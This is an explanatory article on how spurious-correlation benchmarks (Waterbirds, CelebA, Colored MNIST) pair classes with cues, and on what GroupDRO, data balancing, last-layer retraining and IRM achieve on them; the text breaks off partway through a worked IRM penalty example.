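# How benchmarks for spurious correlations pair classes with cues, and what each design shows about robustness algorithms

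## Classes, cues and the table that pairs them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but does not make the answer correct. An image classifier, a program that learns from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows, can learn such a link and score well while it holds, but when the link breaks, the classifier makes mistakes on pictures a child would find easy. Researchers have built many benchmarks (fixed datasets with a fixed way of scoring) to measure how severe this problem is and whether special training methods prevent it. Benchmarks differ in how they create the link, and this limits what a high or low score can show.

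### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Someone trains a classifier on pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The classifier then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, a simple rule that fits nearly all the training pictures.

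Much the same happens with real photographs as in that thought experiment. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a few pictures of cows through a commercial tagging service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top tag was "cow", with 99% confidence. For cows by the sea, the service returned tags such as "water" and "beach", and in one case "mammal", but never "cow". A few photographs prove little, but the researchers also ran a larger test with wildlife cameras, each fixed in one spot. A classifier trained at ten locations misnamed the animal in 19% of new pictures from those locations and in 41% of pictures from new ones. The background can explain only part of this gap, because lighting and camera angle also changed between locations, and even when the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, error was 8% at the familiar locations and 20% at the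 new ones.

In the cow and camel example, the two animals are the classes. The ground is the cue, a feature that goes along with the class in training but does not define it. Many papers call it a spurious attribute or a bias. The animal's shape is a core feature, which does define the class. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines core features as those whose distribution within a class is the same in training and test data, and spurious features as those whose distribution differs. On this definition, a feature is spurious only relative to a particular pair of datasets. Grass is a good sign of a cow if every future picture comes from the same farms, but a model that relies on it can do worse on pictures from elsewhere.

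### The class-by-cue table

A benchmark designer decides how many pictures to include of each class with each cue. These numbers go in a class-by-cue table, which has a row for every class and a column for every cue. The table below describes an invented training set of 100 pictures of cows and 100 of camels, with 95 of each showing the animal against its usual background.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
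| Cow | 95 | 5 |
| Camel | 5 | 95 |

All the pictures in one cell form a group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define one group for each pair of class and attribute, so the number of groups is the number of classes times the number of cues, here four. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses the same pairs and adds the assumption, suited to photographs, that the foreground determines the class and the background determines the attribute. A cue can also be a word. In one task that Sagawa and colleagues study, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "never" is associated with contradiction because of the habits of the paid workers who wrote the sentences.

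The five cows on sand and five camels on grass are counterexamples, which are training examples whose cue usually appears with another class. They matter more than their number suggests because they are the only pictures where predicting from the ground gives the wrong class and predicting from the shape gives the right one. Barsbey and colleagues call them bias-conflicting examples and set their share at 2.5% to 10% in the artificial datasets they use.

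Some pictures fit neither description. If 20 cows and 20 camels stood in front of a white wall, the wall would be a neutral background, because it appears equally often with every class and so doesn't help predict the class. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that benchmarks have too few such examples. In the existing benchmarks they examined, every example carries a feature that shifts the odds between classes by more than a set amount. For the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, 8% of examples do. So the table above, with most examples in the two diagonal cells, is typical of benchmarks but much less typical of data that nobody arranged.

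### What ordinary training does with the table

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It adjusts the classifier to make the average error over all N training examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/N) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example N)

This average gives every picture the same weight, so in the table above, the 190 pictures that the ground rule classifies correctly outweigh the ten that it gets wrong. The formula does not distinguish a link that will last from one that will not.

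The shape of the animal settles the class in every picture, so it is a little strange that a classifier would use the ground. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) discuss two earlier explanations: the core feature may be noisy, so that the cue adds real information, or the cue may be easier to learn. They then built tasks in which neither explanation applies, and ERM still failed. In one task, a simple linear classifier can separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and one extra number stands in for the background colour. As they strengthened the link between that number and the class in training, accuracy fell steadily on a test set where the link was completely reversed. They trace the failure to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical,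 and show that without these imbalances the classifiers in such easy tasks do not use the cue.

A robustness algorithm is a training method meant to make a classifier rely less on cues than it would under ERM. Sagawa and colleagues, for instance, minimize the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss over all examples. They measure worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Suppose a classifier has learned to label pictures by the ground alone. On new pictures in the same proportions as the table, its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every cow on sand wrong.

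Some algorithms need training data divided into environments, which are labelled portions collected or built under different conditions. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one environment and 90% in another, because the second set of pictures comes from a different country. Each environment then has its own class-by-cue table. A cow's shape is equally good evidence in both, but the value of a green background as evidence changes, and an algorithm that compares the environments can use that change to rule out the background. ERM pools the data and loses this information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling loses it too. The makers of MNIST, the best-known set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers evenly between training and test data, which hides what stays the same from one writer to the next. Environment labels help only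 if the cue's reliability differs between environments. If both countries had the same 95/5 table, comparing them would give an algorithm no reason to reject grass as a cue.

### Changed proportions and unseen combinations

Relying on the cue raises a model's average accuracy when the test set has the same proportions as the training set. Designers therefore change the table for the test set when they want an out-of-distribution test, meaning one whose data differ systematically from the training data.

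A benchmark can keep every cell of the table occupied and change only the proportions between training and test. For example, the classifier trains on a few cows on sand and is tested on many. The most drastic change is a reversal, in which cues appear with different classes than they did in training. In the version that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, all the test cows are in deserts and all the camels are in meadows, so a classifier that relies on the ground gets every image wrong.

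Alternatively, designers can leave a cell empty in training and fill it in the test. A cow on sand is then a combination that the classifier has never met, although it has met cows and it has met sand. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, call this a compositional shift. (The new camera locations of Beery and colleagues are a different matter again, since there the background itself was new.)

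This difference decides what an algorithm has to work with. If there are five cows on sand, an algorithm can make them count for more. If there are none, there is nothing to count, and the algorithm needs an assumption about how animals and backgrounds combine. Mahajan and colleagues assume that class and background each contribute a separate term to the logarithm of a picture's probability, and that these terms add up, apart from a constant for each combination. Under that assumption three full cells are enough to work out the fourth:

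cow on sand = cow on grass − camel on grass + camel on sand

They prove that a model can extrapolate to any combination it can reach by sums of this kind, with weights that add up to one, and to no others. In theory, then, a model can handle a two-by-two table with one empty cell. When both counterexample cells are empty, no such sum reaches either of them, because cow and grass always appear together.

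Papers name these tests inconsistently, so the table of classes and cues is a safer guide to a test's design than its name. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, use "subpopulation shift" for changed proportions, where every kind of test data also occurs in training, and "domain generalization" for test data from new sources. They admit that the border is blurred, since a source may occur in training but only very rarely. *BREEDS* (2020) uses "subpopulation shift" for nearly the opposite case, where the test subpopulations are entirely missing from training, such as new breeds of dog under the label "dog". *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (2019) has clearer terms, "proportional bias" for changed proportions and "compositional bias" for contexts that some class lacks in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, include both changed proportions and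 missing attributes in their four-way classification of subpopulation shift.

### Four questions to ask of a benchmark

1. How many classes does each cue go with?
2. Which cells of the training table are empty?
3. Does the link between cue and class vary between environments?
4. What does the test set do to the link?

In the invented example of cows and camels, each kind of ground appears mainly with one animal, no cell of the table is empty, there is a single environment, and the test set has not yet been chosen.

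Benchmarks fall into two families, depending on how many classes each cue goes with. In a one-to-one design, each cue goes with a single class, as grass does with cows. In a many-to-many design, a set of cues goes with a set of classes, so a cue narrows down the class without determining it. For example, cows and horses might both appear equally often on grass and in woodland, while camels and goats both appear equally often on sand and on rock. Grass then rules out camels and goats but leaves cows and horses equally likely.

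*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the many-to-many design to image classification and illustrates it with migration. In summer, one pair of species lives in the tundra and forest of eastern Russia and another pair lives by the lakes and mountains of the west. In winter the two pairs change places. Because two species share each landscape, a classifier cannot fit the summer pictures by scenery alone and has to learn something about the animals. It may still use the scenery to narrow the choice to one pair of species, in which case it will misclassify the winter pictures.

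### How much the cue gives away

Cue-only accuracy is the best accuracy that a rule can reach using only the cue. It equals the sum of the largest number in each column of the training table, divided by the table's total. For the 95/5 table that gives (95 + 95)/200, or 95%. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure for a model that looks only at the background in Waterbirds, a real benchmark of bird pictures on land and water backgrounds. Cue-only accuracy can change when the same rule is applied to other data. If every cue in the test data appears with the opposite class, the rule that scored 95% in training scores 0%.

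Mutual information measures the strength of the link in bits. With C for the class and S for the cue,

I(S;C) = H(C) − H(C|S)

Here H(C), the entropy of the class, is the uncertainty about the class before anyone knows the cue, and H(C|S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of cows and camels, H(C) is 1 bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. On grass the odds are 95 to 5, and the remaining uncertainty is

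−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits

Sand gives the same figure, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.286, or about 0.714 bits.

If there are no counterexamples, so that all 100 cows are on grass and all 100 camels are on sand, cue-only accuracy rises to 100%, H(C|S) falls to zero and the mutual information reaches the full 1 bit. The change in accuracy looks small, but a classifier that has learned the ground now gives the same answers on every training picture as one that has learned the animal, and more pictures of the same kind would not tell them apart.

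| Training set | Cue-only accuracy | Uncertainty left, in bits | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cows and 100 camels, each split 50/50 between grass and sand | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 100 cows and 100 camels, split 95/5 | 95% | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 100 cows and 100 camels, no counterexamples | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 190 cows and 10 camels, each split 50/50 | 95% | 0.286 | 0 |

In the last row, always answering "cow" is right 95% of the time, and knowing the ground does not improve on that. For this reason, Kuang and colleagues object to measures that use only the probability of a class given a cue, since a very common class makes that probability high even when cue and class are unrelated. Cue-only accuracy therefore means little until it is compared with the share of the most common class. Mutual information already accounts for how common each class is, but it averages over all cues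 and can hide one highly predictive cue among many weak ones, so Kuang and colleagues prefer to measure each cue value separately.

Neither number depends on the classifier. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) point out in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that mutual information measures how often cue and class occur together, but not how easily a model can learn either of them. In their example of coloured digits, a model that works only in greyscale cannot use the link between colour and digit, however strong that link is in the table.

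## Waterbirds and CelebA: two classes, two cues and every combination present

Waterbirds and a hair-colour task built on CelebA became the usual benchmarks for robustness algorithms after Sagawa and colleagues used them in 2019. Waterbirds contains images of birds on land and water backgrounds, and CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. Each benchmark has two classes and two cues, so its class-by-cue table has four cells, all of which contain training examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still reports experiments on both and calls them widely used.

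### Pasted birds and sorted faces

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from an existing set of bird photographs that came with a pixel-by-pixel outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and every other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from a second collection, showing either water (oceans or natural lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

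| Waterbirds, training set | Land | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) print these four counts with land and water swapped throughout. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, state that the group of 56 consists of waterbirds on land.

The cue-only accuracy of the training set is

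(3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0%

Always answering "landbird" would score 76.8%, and predicting from the background alone would score about 18 points higher. The mutual information between background and class is 0.54 bits, out of 0.78 bits of uncertainty about the class.

Sagawa and colleagues used the CelebA images unaltered. The dataset already had labels for many traits of each face, and they chose blond hair as the class and male as the cue. The counts are again from Idrissi and colleagues.

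| CelebA, training set | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Unlike in the first table, most faces in both cue groups here belong to the same class. Most women and most men are not blond, so the best rule that uses only gender always predicts "not blond". Its accuracy is (71,629 + 66,874) / 162,770, or 85.1%, the same as the best rule that uses no input. The mutual information between gender and hair color is only 0.08 bits. The link appears only within the blond class, where 94% of the faces are women. A classifier that fails on blond men may therefore be relying on gender, but it may also have had too few blond faces to learn from, and worst-group accuracy alone does not separate these two causes.

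Faces also carry many cues besides gender, the benchmark's chosen cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, examined the internal representation of a network trained by ERM to classify hair colour. Blond faces lay close to female ones, and the non-blond faces formed clusters of young people and of people with beards, although the network was trained without labels for gender, age or beards. An algorithm could stop using gender but keep using beards, and its score over the four groups might barely change. Later benchmarks such as UrbanCars deliberately include two cues. CelebA's gender label is also crude, because it is a single yes-or-no attribute and neither value may fit the person.

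An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues suggests that the score does not depend heavily on the exact choice of label. They replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four distractor traits, such as eyeglasses and smiling, making 64 groups. The algorithm described below then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for ERM. Wearing lipstick correlates with gender strongly enough to substitute for it. Likewise, an algorithm that works on the gender groups may be correcting for several related traits at once, and the score does not show which ones.

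In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water, so the background no longer helps predict the class. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the backgrounds because they made the pictures themselves. For CelebA they kept the official split, and the test is hard only because each group is scored separately.

### Why a full table suits reweighting

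A Waterbirds classifier that uses the background alone misclassifies only 184 + 56 = 240 training pictures, an error of 5%. Weighting each picture in inverse proportion to the size of its group makes all four groups count equally.

| Group | Share of the ordinary average | Weight per picture when groups count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 6.5 |
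| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 1.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 21.4 |

Each waterbird on land now counts 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Every cell of the weighted table holds a quarter of the total, so the cue-only accuracy drops to 50% and the mutual information to zero. A rule that recognises the bird still has zero error, so training on the weighted average favours it over the background rule.

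This works only because no cell is empty. It also helps that the test set contains the same four groups as the training set, in different proportions. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, explicitly contrast this setting with out-of-distribution tests, noting that all groups are present in training, validation and test. A high score is therefore evidence that an algorithm makes good use of rare counterexamples, but poor evidence of how it would handle a combination absent from training.

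### GroupDRO: training on the worst group

Equal weights correct for the size of a group but not for its difficulty. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues tested, group distributionally robust optimisation or GroupDRO, adjusts the weights during training according to the loss in each group. It minimises the worst-group loss, which for a model with parameters θ means finding

min over θ of max over g of L(g, θ)

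where L(g, θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. The algorithm needs to know the group of every training example, though not of test examples.

An earlier method trained on whichever group was worst at each moment, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. They instead keep a weight q for each group, with the four weights adding up to one, and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a group g at random, each with the same chance, then draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
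2. Replace q(g) by q(g) × exp(η × ℓ), where η is a small step size, and divide all four weights by their sum.
3. Move the parameters θ in the direction that lowers the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to q(g).

In practice they use small batches of examples instead of single ones. The exponential in step 2 makes the weight of a badly classified group grow quickly. In an invented example, the model has learned the background, and its loss stays at 0.05 on the two large groups, 1.5 on landbirds on water and 3 on waterbirds on land. All weights start at a quarter and η is 0.1. After ten draws from each group, the weights have grown by factors of e^0.05, e^1.5 and e^3, or about 1.05, 4.5 and 20. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the waterbirds on land have 75% of the weight, though they are only 56 pictures, about 1% of the training set. The landbirds on water have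 17%, and the two large groups share the remaining 8%. In a real run the losses would change, and as the model improved on waterbirds on land, their weight would grow more slowly and other groups could catch up.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of fixed weights could do the same job as GroupDRO if the loss were convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In a toy problem with two data points, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. On the real benchmarks, GroupDRO had a modest advantage over equal group weights, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% versus 88.0% on Waterbirds and 88.9% versus 83.3% on CelebA.

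### Memorisation and the need for regularisation

Those figures come from a search over many settings. With ordinary settings, GroupDRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The table gives the worst-group test accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured with a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs.

| Training setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
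|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best result of a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

A large network can fit every training picture, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, including the worst one, so reweighting has almost no loss left to reduce. But the network may have fitted the rare pictures by memorising them, which does not help it classify new waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues show this mechanism in a linear classifier with one cue, one core feature and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the cue to separate the large groups and the noise to memorise the exceptions.

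Regularisation means any measure that keeps a model from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on large parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, or stopped training after a single pass through the data. The network then made errors on some training pictures, and with ERM these errors fell in the small groups. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.7% on the training pictures. GroupDRO's was 97.5% on the training pictures and 84.6% on the test pictures.

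The remaining gap came mostly from differences in group size. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. The added term is about eight times larger for a group of 56 than for one of 3,498, so GroupDRO gives more weight to the small group. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 examples. With the best GroupDRO models, average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA.

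With only two classes, a coin toss scores 50% in every group. ERM's 41.1% on CelebA is therefore worse than guessing, and an algorithm could raise it by about nine points without learning anything. Two classes also make it easy to correct a cue, because any evidence against "waterbird" is equally strong evidence for "landbird". *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) similarly objects that evaluation had been limited to a very simple case, with two classes, two groups in each, and a cue that networks learn very early in training. Results from this case may not hold for problems with a dozen classes or a subtle cue.

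### Balancing the data does nearly as well

GroupDRO gives rare groups more weight in a fairly elaborate way. Idrissi and colleagues asked how much of its advantage remains when it is compared with plain balancing. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, repeated each combination five times, and chose the best combination by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
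|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Equal weight for each class | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Equal weight for each group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Every group cut to the size of the smallest | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

The standard deviations range from one to almost four points, so the last three rows are effectively tied. The first row is more surprising because ERM scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in the best result of Sagawa and colleagues, with the same kind of network and the same data. Most of GroupDRO's apparent advantage on Waterbirds disappears after a different and more thorough search for good ERM settings.

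But that search needed group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy across these two benchmarks and two text datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. So the "No" in the table applies only to training, since all five methods were tuned on a validation set in which someone who knew the cue had labelled it. Waterbirds also makes tuning easier because its validation set is as balanced as its test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what a practitioner would normally have.

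Balancing the classes does not remove the cue. In Waterbirds, each class has the same 95/5 split, so equal class weights leave the cue-only accuracy at 95%, and the gain over ERM was only 0.6 points. In CelebA, equal class weights make gender more useful. The best rule based on gender alone is then 71% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Worst-group accuracy still rose by about three points. This is consistent with the suspicion that CelebA is hard partly because it has few blond faces overall, but a three-point difference is within the noise.

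The crudest method is to cut every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this keeps 4 × 56 = 224 pictures and discards more than 95% of the training set, yet it has the highest score in the column. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Very large models tend towards solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. A model that uses the background has only a few hundred exceptions to memorise, and giving those exceptions extra weight does not change that. After subsampling, the exceptions make up half the data, so using the background no longer reduces the number of examples to memorise. The measurements of Idrissi and colleagues agree with this explanation. With only weak regularisation, subsampling groups lost 1.5 points on average, reweighting them lost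 12 and GroupDRO lost about 10.

Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods fail to make good use of the full data. They also ask whether such benchmarks represent a real problem. Their doubt is about how hard the tasks are, since both benchmarks do comparatively well on the validity measures of Bell and colleagues. GroupDRO's result on one of the text datasets is a reason not to dismiss it. In the contradiction task, where the cue is a negation word such as "never", GroupDRO reached 78.0% and the next best method 69.6%. Few sentences in that dataset contain a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing therefore discards too much data to correct for a mild cue, whereas GroupDRO can make a smaller correction. On this view, simple balancing is enough on Waterbirds because the cue is present in every picture and nearly always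 matches the class.

### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of a neural network turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features. A network that relies on the background may never have learned features for what a waterbird looks like, or it may have learned them but give the background too much weight in the last layer.

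Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished between the two possibilities. They trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds with more or fewer counterexamples, then tested them on the usual images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst group, usual test | Worst group, grey background |
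|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any counterexamples and failed badly on the usual test, but with the background removed it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. The scores for a whole picture were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up in this way, reducing the background's contribution should be enough to correct the failure.

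In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues first train the network by ERM on the skewed data, without group labels. They then replace the last layer with one fitted to a small subset of the validation data that has equally many examples from each group. Since the rest of the network stays fixed, this second stage is ordinary logistic regression. They repeat it on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, similar to GroupDRO's results. The comparison is slightly uneven because the new last layer is trained on validation examples that GroupDRO uses only for choosing settings. They argue that anyone who has such labelled examples should train on them.

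Qiu and colleagues later removed the need for a balanced set. They hold back a fifth of the training data and weight each held-back example in proportion to exp(−γp), adjusted for class size, where p is the probability that the first model assigned to the correct class. Counterexamples get a low p and so a high weight. On Waterbirds, with γ at 4.4, each of the four groups received between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although the method used no group labels to set the weights.

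This suggests that Waterbirds tests how a classifier weighs features it already has, so an algorithm could do very well on it without helping a network discover a core feature. One reason for caution is that the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a simple cue in the top half, the digit 0 or 1, and a harder core feature in the bottom half. When the cue was always right in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training a new last layer could still recover the core feature when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when the network had to tell cars from trucks, because the features it had learned were inadequate and reweighting them was not enough.

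### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly starts from CLIP, a family of models that learned from images paired with text. A CLIP model can classify a picture without any further training (zero-shot) by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". Zhu and colleagues kept two CLIP models fixed and trained only small classifiers on their features. These are the worst-group accuracies:

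| Method | Smaller model, Waterbirds | Smaller model, CelebA | Larger model, Waterbirds | Larger model, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.2% | 55.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 65.9% | 28.3% |
| GroupDRO | 75.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 73.2% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| Their own method | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |

Even with better pretraining, ERM still fails on both benchmarks, and with the smaller model it does far worse than with the ResNet-50 of 2019. A different linear classifier on the same features reaches 84.3% on Waterbirds, which agrees with the finding about last layers. The models in the zero-shot row had no training on either benchmark, yet the larger one still got only about a quarter of the worst group right, so the benchmark's table cannot be the cause. Any cue these models rely on must come from the pretraining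 data, for which nobody has made such a table.

The method of Zhu and colleagues needs no group labels in training. It removes whatever matches the class names from the image features, trains a deliberately biased classifier on the remainder, and treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as probable counterexamples. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, need few cue labels, because they have an expert label the cue in a small number of pictures and infer it for the rest. On Waterbirds, with CLIP features, worst-group accuracy was 58.1% for a plain classifier, 79.4% for a reweighted one and 87.1% for their method.

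None of these Waterbirds scores beats the 91.4% that GroupDRO reached in 2019 or the 92.9% that last-layer retraining reached in 2022. On CelebA, the gain since 2019 is about two points. The newer methods need fewer labels, which matters in practice, but the benchmarks have little room left to show that one algorithm is more robust than another.

Differences in set-up now affect scores more than most differences between algorithms do. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which covers both datasets, the worst-group accuracy of ERM ranges from 20% to 84%, and the robust methods average between 63% and 95%. These figures exclude 33 of 200 runs that scored below a minimum. The ResNet-50 results are also far from published values, partly because the experiments refit only the last layer and use a different evaluation set. Beating a score copied from another paper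 by two or three points is therefore weak evidence that a new algorithm is better.

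## Colored MNIST: one cue per class, reversed at test

Most methods that do well on Waterbirds and CelebA give extra weight to rare counterexamples. On Colored MNIST, an algorithm can instead compare two environments of training pictures. Colour predicts the class better in one than in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a robustness algorithm that favours features whose link with the class is the same in every environment.

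### How each picture gets its label and colour

The raw material is MNIST, whose handwritten digits are grey. Arjovsky and colleagues put every picture through three steps:

1. They merge the ten digits into two classes. Digits 0–4 get the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 get the label 1.
2. They flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
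3. They pick the colour that matches the final label, green for 0 and red for 1, and then switch to the other colour with probability p. In the two training environments p is 0.2 and 0.1, and in the test environment it is 0.9.

For every 100 pictures with each final label, this gives on average:

| Final label | Training, p = 0.2 | Training, p = 0.1 | Test, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 green, 20 red | 90 green, 10 red | 10 green, 90 red |
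| 1 | 20 green, 80 red | 10 green, 90 red | 90 green, 10 red |

Colored MNIST pairs each class with its own colour, and every combination of class and colour appears in the training data. Counterexamples to this pairing make up 15% of the pooled training data, three times their share in Waterbirds. The test set reverses the pairing for 90% of its pictures and keeps it for the other 10%.

### Why colour beats shape

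A perfect reader of digits gets only 75% of the final labels right, because step 2 flipped the rest.

| Rule | Training, p = 0.2 | Training, p = 0.1 | Both together | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the pooled training data, colour carries 0.39 bits of information about the label and shape only 0.19. Using both cues is no more accurate than using colour alone, because colour is the better guide even when the two disagree. For example, a green digit from 5–9 has label 1 only 35% of the time. A learner that maximises accuracy on these two environments would therefore follow colour on every image, even with unlimited data.

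This results from the label noise, not from how the benchmark pairs classes with cues. Without step 2, the table of labels and colours would be the same, but shape would be right 100% of the time and colour still only 85%. Waterbirds is like that, since the bird always determines the class. ERM's failure on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence that neural networks prefer easy cues, because colour is the better predictor in training. The tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues are better evidence for that preference because they have no label noise.

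### What IRM requires of a classifier

IRM splits the classifier in two. A function Φ turns the picture into a representation, and a second function w predicts the label from that representation. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments

subject to: w is the best possible choice for Φ in each training environment separately

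If Φ keeps only the colour, the best w gives a red picture an 80% chance of having label 1 in the environment with p = 0.2 and a 90% chance in the other. No single w is best in both, so the constraint excludes this representation. If Φ keeps only the shape, the best w gives a digit from 5–9 a 75% chance of having label 1 in both environments, which satisfies the constraint. Keeping both features also violates the constraint, because a green digit from 5–9 has label 1 with probability 43% in one environment and 25% in the other. With p = 0.15 in both environments, colour would also satisfy the constraint, and IRM would use it instead of shape because colour gives a lower loss.

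Giving one environment more weight than the other does not have the same effect, because in any mixture of the two, colour predicts the label correctly between 80% and 90% of the time, still more often than shape does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that minimising the loss in the worst environment amounts to such a weighting. GroupDRO could avoid this problem on Waterbirds because its groups were combinations of class and cue, but defining those groups requires labels for the cue. IRM needs only a label for the environment each picture came from.

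### The practical penalty

The exact objective is hard to optimise, since every constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a version called IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction directly and w is just the number 1:

minimise over Φ: the sum over e of R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²

If multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

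The numbers above show how it works. Code the labels and colours as +1 and −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The best rule that uses only colour on the pooled data predicts 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. Its slope is

0.7 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.07 for p = 0.2

0.7 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.07 for p = 0.1

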